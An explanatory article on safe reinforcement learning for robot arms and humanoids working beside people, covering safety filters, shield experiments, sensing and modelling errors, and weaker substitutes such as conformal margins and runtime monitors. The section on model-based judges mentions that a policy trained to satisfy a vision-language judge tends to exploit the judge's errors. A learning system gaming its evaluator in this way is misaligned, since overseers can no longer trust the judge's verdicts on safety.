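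ATACOM, short for acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold, gives the policy only safe directions to choose from, so there are no proposals to reject. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, turn each limit into an equation by adding an extra variable. For the 0.3-metre limit, the equation is

(0.3 − d) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0,

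so μ is the remaining margin. The combinations of d and μ that satisfy the equation form a line. With many joints and limits they form a curved surface, the constraint manifold. The policy's output selects a direction along this surface, and the robot cannot break a limit without leaving it.

A digital controller moves the robot in short straight steps, so each step along a curved surface ends slightly off it. The control law therefore includes a second term to pull the robot back, which *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the contraction term. The developers acknowledge in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) that small violations remain, although faster control can make them as small as desired. Liu and colleagues later proved that bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations. They also used the method to fine-tune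 a policy on a real robot arm playing air hockey, without needing a backup policy or solving an optimisation problem at every step.

To use ATACOM, designers need to know how the robot moves and to write its limits as smooth functions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) extends the method to tasks with people by using a learned estimate of distance, so safety depends on that estimate. The developers warn that ATACOM keeps the robot safe at each step but not over the long run. They compare the problem to a prey animal that avoids each predator in turn until a group surrounds it. Two workers reaching in from opposite sides could trap a robot arm in the same way.

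### Comparing the filters

Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and holding a drone steady under random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. No filtered run broke a safety limit, but unfiltered runs broke limits during training and continued to do so after their performance had levelled off.

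There were no violations, as the proof predicts, so the filter's effect on learning is more informative. Filtered policies earned more reward than unfiltered ones at the start of training and learned about as fast or faster. On the drone task, random replacement earned more on average than projection or masking and intervened much less often. With a penalty for interventions, replacement and projection both beat the average unfiltered policy.

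Part of the reason seems to be that a projected action usually takes the robot to the edge of the safe region, where fewer verified actions remain. A few bad proposals in a row can then leave it with hardly any choice. Small numerical errors there can also make the optimisation problem unsolvable, so the filter needs a fail-safe action anyway. Masking probably performed worse because it requires a centred range.

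The comparison used two tasks with at most six state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues want it repeated on harder tasks. The result is still encouraging for the tool-passing arm, because braking plus a penalty was among the best combinations and is also the simplest to build.

### Provable safety for more complex robots

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, prove safety only for a small region around a steady state, such as a drone hovering, where a simple controller can keep the robot indefinitely. They then train a backup policy to bring the robot into that region quickly. This approach avoids computing the whole safe region.

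Before each action, the program simulates what the backup policy would do over the next second or two. The current state counts as safe if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in the proven region. The filter then changes the task policy's action as little as necessary to keep such an escape available. The backup policy can be an unverified neural network, because the simulation checks the particular escape the robot would use. Goodall and Belardinelli's method also looks ahead with a backup controller, but it predicts the path with a model learned from data, whereas Yun and colleagues assume that the robot's motion is known exactly.

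Tests of the method used a simulated drone with ten state variables. The drone had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling, so it could not follow the whole loop and stay safe. Each method had ten training runs, each followed by 1,000 test flights.

| Method | Flights below the ceiling | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |
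| Filter with hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Switch to a backup, added after training | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Control barrier function | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Heavy penalty, no filter | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Light penalty, no filter | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

All the filters kept the drone below the ceiling, but some allowed it far more freedom. The learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. The control barrier function did badly largely because the version tested could adjust only the drone's thrust, not its rotation.

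The filter needs 0.62 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for most robots. Training the backup took about 40 minutes and training the task policy took nearly 13 hours, but safety does not depend on the task policy's training because the proof holds for any task policy, even one that is still learning. The proof does not yet apply to a worker's hand, since the tests were all in simulation and the ceiling never moved.

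Another approach is to learn the filter itself. *FAITH* (2026) trains one for robots with many state variables and stores old unsafe experiences so that the filter doesn't forget them. The robot, or a simulated copy of it, must have had those experiences first, so the filter cannot offer the same protection from the first step.

### Does the policy come to depend on the filter?

A policy trained with a safety filter may never learn to be safe without it. When Yun and colleagues switched off the filter on their best-tracking policy, the drone crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 flights, by an average of 49 centimetres at the highest point. During training, the filter had corrected every unsafe proposal, so the policy lost little by making them.

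A policy trained with a safety filter does not always come to depend on it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, then tested them with the safety filter ("run time assurance") on and off. The results below are for PPO, a common learning algorithm, with one type of filter. Success means completing the task.

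| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes become dependent on the safety filter, and that the random seed partly determines which ones do. The penalty made dependence less likely, but it still occurred in the two-dimensional docking task. Soft actor-critic was less prone to it than PPO.

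Carr, Jansen and colleagues found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that removing a safety filter gradually can be safer than switching it off abruptly. They trained policies on six grid-world tasks where the learner could not see the full state. Without a filter, 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes ended in a violation, on average. With a filter throughout, none did. When they switched the filter off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, there were 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards. When they instead gradually lowered the probability of applying it, there were 27 during training and 5 afterwards.

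A fading filter lets a few unsafe actions through so that the policy can learn their consequences. That is acceptable in a simulator but not beside a worker. Even the remaining 5 violations would be too many. If they also came from 5,000 episodes, the rate is one in 1,000, and an arm that makes a handover every minute would commit a violation about every two working days.

Yang and colleagues trained a policy entirely in simulation, using both a filter and a reward for staying clear of the limit. A Unitree G1 humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. They wanted to remove the filter because a humanoid has little spare computing power and its estimate of its own state is noisy. Their result shows that a policy can learn much of what a filter enforces, but removing the filter also removes the mathematical guarantee.

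These findings are compatible because whether a policy can do without its filter depends on the task, the algorithm and whether training discouraged unsafe proposals. The question matters less if the filter stays on. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained behind an ideal filter, one that blocks only actions that would take the robot out of the largest possible safe region, can perform as well as the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays in place afterwards. Real filters block more actions than that, so they may still reduce performance somewhat.

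Using the same filter during and after training also has a practical benefit. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues that the policy then learns to avoid needless interventions. In the drone experiment, adding the filter only after training kept every flight safe, but training with it reduced tracking errors by a further 41% to 45%.

Leaving the filter on seems clearly better for a robot near people, but the policy's dependence on it still matters because filters run on hardware that can fail. If the tool-passing arm's policy has learned to propose lunges that the filter always blocks, the first lunge after a failure will reach the worker. Engineers can reduce this risk by penalising interventions during training, and they can measure the remaining risk by running each new policy in a simulator with the filter off.

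## What has been shown with people in the robot's workspace?

The clearest measurement of the danger early training poses to a person, and of how well a safety filter removes it, comes from a simulated robot and a recorded human. Real people have since worked beside robots with similar filters, but those robots ran finished policies or scripted movements. None of the experiments put a real person next to a policy that was still exploring. Zhang and colleagues call exploration the most safety-critical phase of learning tasks that involve contact.

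### A check every 4 milliseconds

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, used soft actor-critic to train a simulated six-joint arm mounted on a worktable. Every 200 milliseconds, the policy picks a target angle for each joint, up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees) from its present angle. A safety filter, which they call a shield, runs much faster. Every 4 milliseconds, or about 50 times per action, it goes through these steps:

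1. Take the next 4 milliseconds of the planned movement, and add a fail-safe movement that brakes the arm to a full stop along the same path.
2. Compute every place the arm will occupy until it is at rest.
3. Compute every place the person could reach in that time, assuming that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second and that the measured positions are accurate to within a known error.
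4. If the arm and the person cannot meet, carry out the next 4 milliseconds of the plan. Otherwise, carry out the fail-safe movement from the last successful check.

To make the comparison fast, the program encloses each link of the arm and each part of the body in a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. Two capsules overlap if the distance between their centre lines is less than the sum of their radii. A check takes about half a millisecond on average. The arm starts at rest and always has a verified stop ready, as the induction proof for safety filters requires.

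The joints turn at up to 2 radians per second. In an emergency they brake at 10 radians per second squared, and the braking takes 0.025 seconds to build up. A stop from full speed therefore takes

2/10 + 0.025 = 0.225 seconds,

during which a person moving at 2 metres per second covers 45 centimetres. From a quarter of full speed, the stop takes 0.075 seconds and the person covers 15 centimetres. The arm can therefore keep working quite close to someone, provided it moves slowly.

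### 6,000 attempts beside a recorded person

The simulated person's movements came from a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to a table and working with a wrench. Thumm and Althoff shifted the recording by up to 20 centimetres and delayed it by up to a second so that the policy could not memorise it. The simulated person could not react to the robot.

Each training run had 6,000 episodes of up to 20 seconds. The first 5,000 actions, nearly 17 minutes of robot time, were random. In one task, the arm had to reach random positions, some of which the person blocked. In the other, the shortest path to the goal passed through the person, so the arm had to wait or go around them.

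| Task | Shield | Episodes with a dangerous collision | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random goals | Off | About 20% | About 65% by the end |
| Random goals | On | None | About 65% by the end |
| Person in the way | Off | Almost all in the first half of training, about 25% in the second | Never learned to |
| Person in the way | On | None | Learned to go round the person |

On the first task, 20% of 6,000 episodes is about 1,200 dangerous collisions in a single training run. The second task was designed to make collisions likely, so its collision rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, but it shows how long a learner can keep hitting a person who is in the way of the quickest route. Thumm and Althoff also gave the unshielded learner a large penalty for collisions and let it act more often, but neither change helped.

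In the task with random goals, the policy learned slightly faster without the shield. In the task with the person in the way, each collision ended the episode, so the unshielded policy got little experience of what lay beyond the person. The shielded arm stopped instead of colliding, and could then find a way round.

With random goals, the shielded arm still failed in about 35% of episodes at the end of training. In about 10%, the person walked into the stopped arm. Thumm and Althoff count these contacts as safe because the robot is not moving, although someone who walks into a metal arm can still get a bruise. The person's movements were played back from a recording, and a real worker would probably step aside more often. The other 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

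The absence of dangerous collisions follows from the proof, since the simulated person obeyed the speed limit and the program knew where they were. The experiment is more valuable for showing how large the hazard is without the shield, although this evidence comes from variations on a single recording. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) later built the shield into *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of simulated tasks, so that other researchers could train policies with it. They tested six tasks and found that a policy rewarded for imitating an expert could outperform that expert.

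### Allowing gentle contact

Because a handover requires contact, the shield in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* lets the arm keep moving if any contact would stay below an energy limit. The limit depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the arm could trap the person.

The shield checks for possible clamping by testing whether the person could be touching both the arm and a fixed surface, or two links of the arm, at the same time. It rules clamping out if the gap is wider than the body part or if the whole link is moving away from the surface. The distinction between free and clamped contact matters most for sharp tools. For an edged tool, the energy limit is 0.375 joules for a free hand and 0.02 joules for a trapped one. Those limits correspond to speeds of 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second at an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms,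 the value calculated for one posture of the arm in these tests.

To measure how much work the robot could still do, the researchers recorded six people as they stacked blocks, solved a puzzle, drove in screws and assembled parts. The robot stood still during the recordings. They then simulated how far the arm would have got along a scripted path under different safety rules, compared with an arm that ignored the person. These are the results for a blunt gripper:

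| Safety rule | Share of the path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment before contact | 59.2% |
| Limit contact energy, assuming any contact could be clamping | 82.3% |
| Limit contact energy according to the type of contact | 92.6% |

A real user then did the same tasks beside the moving arm. The arm completed 93.7% of its path with the new shield and 55.9% with the rule that stops it before contact, close to the results predicted from the recordings. A factory manager may be tempted to loosen the safety settings of a robot that keeps stopping, and a shield that rarely interferes reduces that temptation.

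The researchers tested the contact limits on instruments instead of people. They pressed the robot arm against a certified force-measuring device, using four tool shapes and the settings for five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They gave the shield the imaginary body part's position, so the measurements don't cover errors in tracking a person.

### Trained policies beside real people

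*Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) used a related safety controller on a real Franka arm that handed a screwdriver to 18 people. The controller has three modes, which stop the arm before any contact, allow slow contact, or make the arm yield when someone pushes it. A large language model reads the user's request, plans the task and chooses the mode. If it chooses badly, the chosen mode still provides its own form of protection, but that protection may not suit the situation.

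The 18 participants could choose how fast and reactive the arm should be. Half picked the middle setting, half picked the fastest, and nobody picked the one for beginners. All but two had experience with robots, so the general public might be more cautious. Seventeen preferred the arm when it followed an instruction to point the handle towards them, and they also rated it as more trustworthy. The language model wrote the handle's direction into the plan as a preference, and the safety controller did not enforce it.

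The study measured preference and trust, and did not report collision rates or contact forces. It is therefore good evidence that people will accept a robot with a safety controller, but it does not test how much that controller reduces danger. The arm's skills came from earlier training on recorded data and did not change during the sessions.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on that point with real people, in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. They trained policies on 50 demonstrations per task and ran them on a real arm, with and without a shield. In the sorting task, the robot put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones, and no contact was allowed. In the handover, the robot took a block from a person's moving hand. In the feeding task, it put a fork into a mouth cut out of a printed face. Each row below describes 30 attempts per setting.

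| Task | Person | Success, shield off | Success, shield on | Time in an unsafe state, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Real | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover | Real | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, vision-language-action model | Real | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | Printed face | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The robot was never in an unsafe state with the shield on, but every attempt with it off included at least one unsafe moment. A state counts as unsafe if the robot could have hit the person with energy above the limit had the person moved in the worst way the model allows, so the last column does not count actual blows. The feeding task had a very strict limit of 0.001 joules to protect the eye. An arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms would reach that limit at less than 3 centimetres per second.

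The 90 shielded attempts beside a real person are too few to establish by themselves that the risk is low. By the rule of three, they show only that violations occur in at most about 3% of attempts. Confidence in the shield has to come mainly from the proof, while the trials show that the shield works with real sensors and still lets the robot do the task.

The shield preserved the success rate because it only slowed the arm along the path the policy had chosen. The policies received no direct information about speed, so slowing the arm did not give them unfamiliar inputs. A control barrier function, which steers the arm away from the person, cut success on the sorting task to 43%. It often pushed the arm into positions that no demonstration had covered, and the policy could not recover. A robot that fine-tunes its policy while this kind of filter changes its actions could have the same problem.

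Römer and colleagues also tested the shield while the arm fed a real person. The arm slowed as it approached the person and withdrew the fork carefully, but the researchers report no measurements from that test.

### Rewards and demonstrations without a proof

Other teams have tried to teach gentle behaviour directly. The *ContactRL* policy, trained with rewards for low force, seldom pressed too hard in simulation. But when Mulkana and colleagues added random variation to its actions to imitate real conditions, the policy made sudden movements late in the approach, so they added a filter for the tests with people that caps the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 joules.

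Twelve participants each held out five kinds of small object in two positions, three times each, for 360 handovers. The force on the hand stayed below 10 newtons throughout, well under the discomfort threshold of 50 newtons. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the filter made the difference. If the unfiltered policy pressed too hard in 0.2% of handovers, as it did in simulation, it would still get through all 360 without doing so about half the time. Mulkana and colleagues had also told participants to be cautious, and some adjusted their hands to help the robot.

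Their filter guarantees less than they suggest. It treats the moving mass as 0.93 kilograms, so it allows speeds up to 0.80 metres per second. In the spring model, a 0.93-kilogram mass at that speed would press on a free hand with about 130 newtons, which is within the specification's limit for a brief contact but well above the paper's own threshold. If the arm's effective mass were 3 kilograms, it would carry almost 1 joule of kinetic energy at the same speed, more than three times the cap. The forces in the trials were therefore probably low in large part because the policy slowed down near the hand, which nobody has proved it will always do.

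In *MobileH2R*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to drive up to a person and take an object from them. They chose imitation over reinforcement learning for safety reasons. The robot learned from demonstrations that a planning program generated in simulation, with mostly computer-generated people. The planner knew where each person would be over the next 1.5 seconds and kept the robot out of that person's way. It also stopped the robot in front of the person, where they could see it.

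The finished policy still touched the simulated person in 10.9% of handovers, averaged over three sets of tests. The rate rose to 16.1% when the demonstrations avoided only the person's current position, although the paper's detailed results average to about 15.5%. The rate was 19.8% when the robot no longer had to finish in front of the person. Careful demonstrations help, but even the best policy touched the person in 20.5% of handovers when the simulated people ran, sat down or danced. A policy trained only on scenes with recorded hand movements did so in 51.5% of those harder tests.

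These figures include any contact, however gentle, so they are not directly comparable with the dangerous collisions in Thumm and Althoff's experiments. They show that a policy can learn from examples of safe behaviour and still touch people regularly after training.

Wang and colleagues also tested the robot with five real people. It completed 24 of 30 simple handovers and 19 of 30 harder ones, in which people sat down, walked downstairs or tried to make the task difficult. The failures included collisions, dropped objects and attempts that ran out of time, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many of each there were. An engineer could add a shield to this policy, as Römer and colleagues did with theirs, but the shield would have to check the movements of the wheels as well as the arm.

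## Where do the guarantees stop?

A proof of safety covers only the situations that its assumptions describe. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* lists the assumptions behind its shield. The proof assumes that the position of each body part is measured to within a known error and delay, that no body part approaches the arm faster than 1.6 metres per second, and that nobody moves into a contact that would hurt them. The arm must also follow its planned path to within a known error, and engineers must know how it moves and which fixed surfaces could trap someone. The shield also relies on stopping as its fail-safe action. As with any filter, an erratic policy tests these assumptions most often.

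### A hand that moves faster than assumed

The usual limits on human speed come from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning light curtains and similar safeguards. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the 2024 edition uses 2.0 metres per second for hands and arms and 1.6 for walking. If the higher speed gives a required distance of more than half a metre, designers may use the lower speed, as long as the result is still at least half a metre. At the lower speed, a system that takes 0.4 seconds to respond needs 64 centimetres, plus some allowances, but a hand moving at 2.0 metres per second would cover 80 centimetres in that time.

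These speeds describe typical approaches. According to the summary published by ANSI, the American standards body, the 2010 edition does not cover running, jumping or falling. The shield's limit of 1.6 metres per second for every body part is also lower than the standard's figure for a nearby hand.

Thumm and Althoff's shield assumes a hand speed of 2.0 metres per second, and their arm needs 0.225 seconds to stop from full speed. Suppose the gripper is 80 centimetres from the turning joint, and a hand is 46 centimetres from where it would meet the gripper. At the assumed speed, the hand needs 0.23 seconds to get there, so the movement passes the check. The faster speeds in this table are hypothetical. The last is the speed a hand would reach if someone walked forward at 1.6 metres per second while reaching out at 2.0.

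| Hand speed | Distance covered while the arm stops | Gripper speed when the hand arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 45 cm | 0 |
| 2.5 m/s | 56 cm | 0.23 m/s |
| 3.0 m/s | 68 cm | 0.47 m/s |
| 3.6 m/s | 81 cm | 0.68 m/s |

If a hand moves only a quarter faster than assumed, it meets the gripper while the gripper is moving slightly above the speed limit for a pinned hand. The best response is to assume a higher hand speed. At an assumed 3.6 metres per second, the arm would need 81 centimetres of clearance to move at full speed. With only 45 centimetres, it would have to stop within 0.125 seconds, which would halve its permitted speed.

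### People react to the robot

A startled person might move suddenly towards the arm. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) had 29 people answer a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby and then approached them, stopping 0 to 25 centimetres from the tablet. Two observers checked the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as jerking shoulders, a frozen posture or widened eyes.

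People showed far more of these signs on the first approach, which they did not expect. Kirschner and colleagues excluded that approach from their model of how often people react, so the model underestimates reactions to a first encounter. A policy that changes every few minutes might surprise people repeatedly.

The researchers then made the arm slow down as it got closer, aiming for reactions in at most 15% of approaches. In a test with 11 people, the arm met this target at distances of 10 centimetres or more. At the closest distance, the two observers counted reactions in 25% and 50% of approaches, even though the arm was moving at only 3 centimetres per second. The study did not measure how fast people's hands moved, so it does not show that startled people exceed the assumed speed limit.

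A person's hand can stay within the speed limit and still break the assumption that nobody moves into a hurtful contact. If a hand moving at 2 metres per second meets a robot arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms coming the other way at 0.42 metres per second, the tissue in the spring model has to absorb about 1.5 joules. That is about three times the 0.52 joules it can take within the force limit. Even if the arm were still, the tissue would have to absorb about 1.05 joules. No filter on the robot can remove the danger that comes from the person's own movement, but a robot that startles people less often can reduce it.

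Thumm and Althoff's tests used recorded motion, as did the simulated tests of the later shield, which allows gentle contact. Recorded motion leaves out these reactions, so both sets of tests probably understate the problem. The later shield was also tested live, but that test measured how far the arm got along its path and did not measure how people reacted.

### A hand the sensors misplace

The later shield's experiments used a laboratory motion-tracking system to locate people. A factory is more likely to use cameras, which make larger errors. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) tested neural networks that find people in colour images and then read their distance from a depth camera. Obstructions and mismatches between the camera's two views can produce false depths. The system therefore discards very small values and, when it tracks joints, averages the depth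 over a window of about 10 by 10 pixels.

Averaging can introduce its own error. If half the window covers a hand 1 metre from the camera and the other half covers a wall 2 metres away, the average puts the hand at 1.5 metres.

Delay matters too. Bricher and Müller found the longest delays when an event happened just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to run most of its processing twice. If one pass takes 0.15 seconds, the delay can approach 0.3 seconds, and in that time a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 60 centimetres.

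Designers can add the worst measured error and delay to the safety distance, but the added distance does not protect a hand the system misses completely. A stricter design treats every place the cameras can't see as if it contained a hand. The tool-passing arm would then have to move slowly near the toolbox even when nobody was there.

### An arm that does not match its model

The shield adds a margin around the arm's predicted positions to allow for tracking error, the gap between the planned path and the real one. A worn gear or a shove from a worker could cause an error larger than that margin. An unexpected error of 3 degrees at one joint shifts a gripper that is 80 centimetres from the joint by about 4 centimetres.

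Engineers can set the allowance by conformance checking, which compares recorded movements with the model and finds error bounds that cover them all. This establishes the bounds only for movements like those recorded. However, even when the policy is erratic, the shield plans the path itself and keeps it within fixed limits on speed and acceleration, so engineers can test the most demanding movements in advance. They need to repeat the tests as the arm wears.

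The model of the arm's dynamics can also be wrong, most simply when it leaves out something the arm is holding. If the arm picks up a 3-kilogram tool that isn't in the model, its effective mass rises from 4.26 to at least 7.26 kilograms, so at 0.42 metres per second it carries at least 0.64 joules instead of the permitted 0.375. The extra weight may also weaken its braking. If the joints decelerate at 7 radians per second squared instead of 10, Thumm and Althoff's arm needs about 0.3 seconds to stop, and a person can cover 60 centimetres in that time instead of 45. A cautious shield would assume the heaviest permitted load until the arm had weighed the object.

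### A stop that causes harm

A stop can hurt someone even when it works as planned. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hynninen and Kyrki in which a robot arm carrying water had to make an emergency stop. When the controller ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. Allowing for the liquid's motion lengthened the stop to 0.87 seconds and reduced the tilt to 5.3 degrees.

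The gentler stop is better if the water is hot, but it takes 0.14 seconds longer, during which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels another 28 centimetres. The shield therefore needs data on what the arm is carrying so that it can begin the stop earlier. If it detects the load only after a person has stepped into the way, any stop may either hit or scald them.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

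A robot arm with brakes stays in place when the power goes off, but a humanoid falls. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* calls this a central problem for the draft ISO standard on balancing robots.

Suppose a humanoid weighs 32 kilograms, is 1.3 metres tall and topples like a rigid rod. While its lean θ is small, it grows according to

θ″ = (3g/2L) θ,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. From rest, a lean of 2 degrees becomes 30 degrees in about one second. The top of the robot reaches the floor at √(3gL), or 6.2 metres per second, and the fall releases about 200 joules. A person underneath would not absorb all of that, but the specification allows only 2.4 joules for a brief blow to the abdomen.

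The controller that keeps the robot upright performs a safety function, but it is often a learned policy, and nobody can calculate a learned policy's failure rate from its parts. Kneeling or sitting down would be a better fail-safe action than cutting the power, but the robot needs power and balance to do either.

One remedy is to freeze the balance controller and let only the part that handles the task keep learning. This removes one source of change, but an erratic arm movement can still shift the robot's weight enough to tip it over. Another is to keep people further away than the robot could reach as it fell, which rules out handovers. Tsai and colleagues mention learned monitors that extend safety checks to toppling and whole-body stopping, but the monitors' estimates can be wrong too. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and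 found that researchers were paying attention to falls, while work on adapting the safety standards lagged behind the technology.

### Tasks that consist of contact

A robot that helps someone dress has to touch them for minutes at a time. The shield that allows gentle contact limits force only during the first half-second of contact and leaves sustained force to a separate controller. In the experiments, that controller reacted within 0.1 seconds. Suppose the robot pulls a sleeve at 0.1 metres per second and the sleeve catches on a thumb. If the taut fabric has a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre, the pull can rise by 50 newtons before the controller reacts.

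Catching, sliding and letting go also change the equations of motion abruptly. Zhang and colleagues note that a single control barrier function often stops being valid when the type of contact changes. A barrier proved for a loose sleeve may not hold for a tight one, so the robot may need a separate proof for each type of contact and a reliable way to detect which type is present.

Some controllers instead limit the total energy the robot can put into its surroundings. That works for light contact but not for lifting a patient. Raising a 60-kilogram person by half a metre takes about 294 joules, over 180 times the 1.6 joules that the shield allows for a blow to the chest. A limit high enough for the lift would also allow a very dangerous blow. Stopping halfway leaves the patient in the air and letting go drops them, so the safe action is to lower them slowly, which requires power, time and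 somewhere to put them.

A shield can limit how fast the arm approaches a worker during a handover, but the arm could still release a heavy tool too early and drop it on the worker's foot.

### Harm that geometry does not describe

Most shields check whether the robot and a person could occupy the same place, but in homes a robot can hurt someone without touching them. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot moving a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm's path is clear, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. A glass can also be too hot to hold but look the same to a camera as a cold one.

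Past events matter as well. In another of their examples, a robot wipes up paint, and a new request interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. If the robot records the cloth as clean, it may later use it on a pale chair. If the cloth held bleach and the chair were a child's high chair, the same mistake could injure someone.

Researchers have started to turn the meaning of a scene into limits on motion. Tsai and colleagues describe a filter that restricted a Franka arm differently when it carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge, and that stopped a robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave. They also report on CORE, a system that works out safety rules from camera images. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, CORE's remaining failures came from errors in interpreting the scene or placing the boundary, not from failure to enforce a correct boundary.

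This suggests that the difficulty in homes is knowing what to forbid. Tsai and colleagues want robots to keep each safety requirement separate from the current task and drop a requirement only when there is evidence that the danger has gone. They also count safely abandoning a task as a good outcome. Their paper, from October 2026, is a research agenda with no experiments of its own, so we don't yet know how well these ideas work.

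### What can replace a proof?

When engineers can't prove that a robot is safe, they can fall back on weaker evidence. In September 2026, Wan and colleagues compared about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour. They judged from the literature, without measuring it, that as checks need fewer resources and happen earlier and more often, a good result becomes weaker evidence of what the robot will do. Formal checks are a partial exception because they need few resources to run and give the strongest guarantees, but those guarantees hold only if the sensors and the model are accurate.

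**Learned certificates.** A neural network can learn a control barrier function that would be too hard to design by hand. The safety proof requires the barrier condition to hold in every state, but training tests only some states. Wan and colleagues note that one prominent method has a theorem for the exact function, but that its experiments never checked the network's approximation. A later theorem covers approximations that are close enough. Checking the condition at every combination of just 10 values for each of a seven-joint arm's 14 state variables would take about three years at a million checks per second, and would still leave the states between those points unchecked. Without verification, a learned certificate may work well as a filter but does not guarantee safety.

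**Conformal prediction** adds a margin taken from past errors. Suppose a program predicts where the worker's hand will be in half a second, and engineers have recorded its errors in n handovers. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and use number k as the margin, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up,

and δ is the acceptable rate of misses. With 99 recorded errors and δ at 0.05, k is 95. If the next handover comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the margin.

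The method needs no model of the errors, but at one handover a minute over an eight-hour day, a 5% miss rate still allows 24 misses. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million would require at least 999,999 recorded errors. The rate is also an average, so a worker with unusually quick hands might exceed the margin much more often.

The guarantee fails when conditions change, as they do during training. Wan and colleagues conclude that a conformal margin holds for a frozen policy but weakens once the policy trains against the check. Some versions allow for a limited shift in conditions. Others recalibrate continuously, but their guarantee applies only in the long run, whereas a drop in performance during fine-tuning may last only 20 minutes.

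Runtime monitors check for signs of trouble, such as unstable actions or unusual activity inside the policy's network. Their statistical guarantees can be misleading. For two of the monitors in the survey, the guarantee limits how often the monitor raises an alarm during a successful attempt, but not how often it misses a failure, which matters more to the person beside the arm. A monitor that measures how familiar the behaviour looks will also miss familiar mistakes.

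**Model-based judges** are usually vision-language models that assess what a robot did by watching it. They can recognise dangers that no written rule covers, such as a spray can on a stove, but they also make errors that a person would not. Wan and colleagues cite a test in which such models accepted a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. A policy trained to satisfy a judge will tend to exploit the judge's errors, so accuracy on ordinary videos is not enough. A good success rate can't replace a safety check either, because in the benchmarks that measure safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

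These substitutes are useful in addition to a fixed shield, especially for harm that geometric checks don't detect. None of them seems strong enough to replace the shield while a policy is still changing.

### Is caution worth the lost speed?

Engineers complain that worst-case assumptions make robots too slow to be useful, and some evidence supports them. Kirschner and colleagues note that planning for the worst possible human movement can keep people and robots far apart even when a sudden movement is unlikely. Bricher and Müller observe that factories often run a robot everywhere at the lowest speed required in any part of its workspace. Their system instead adjusts speed to the nearest person or body part, which cut the time for a screwing task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe it as a feasibility study, not as ready to protect people.

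A less cautious filter usually relies on more information, and each piece of information is another assumption. When the shield in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* distinguished trapped from free contact, the arm completed about ten percentage points more of its path. To make this distinction, the shield needs a map of every surface that could trap someone and the width of each body part. It uses widths that 95% of people do not exceed and assumes that someone will tell the system about an unusually large user. If nobody does, the shield may wrongly treat a gap as too wide to trap that user's arm. With an edged tool, it could then allow nearly 19 times the energy limit for a trapped arm.

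For a finished policy with a long record, ten extra percentage points may justify those assumptions. Caution is much easier to justify early in training, when safety most often depends on those assumptions and the robot does little useful work. The strongest objection to slowing the arm is that it also learns more slowly, so a trainer may have to spend more hours beside it.

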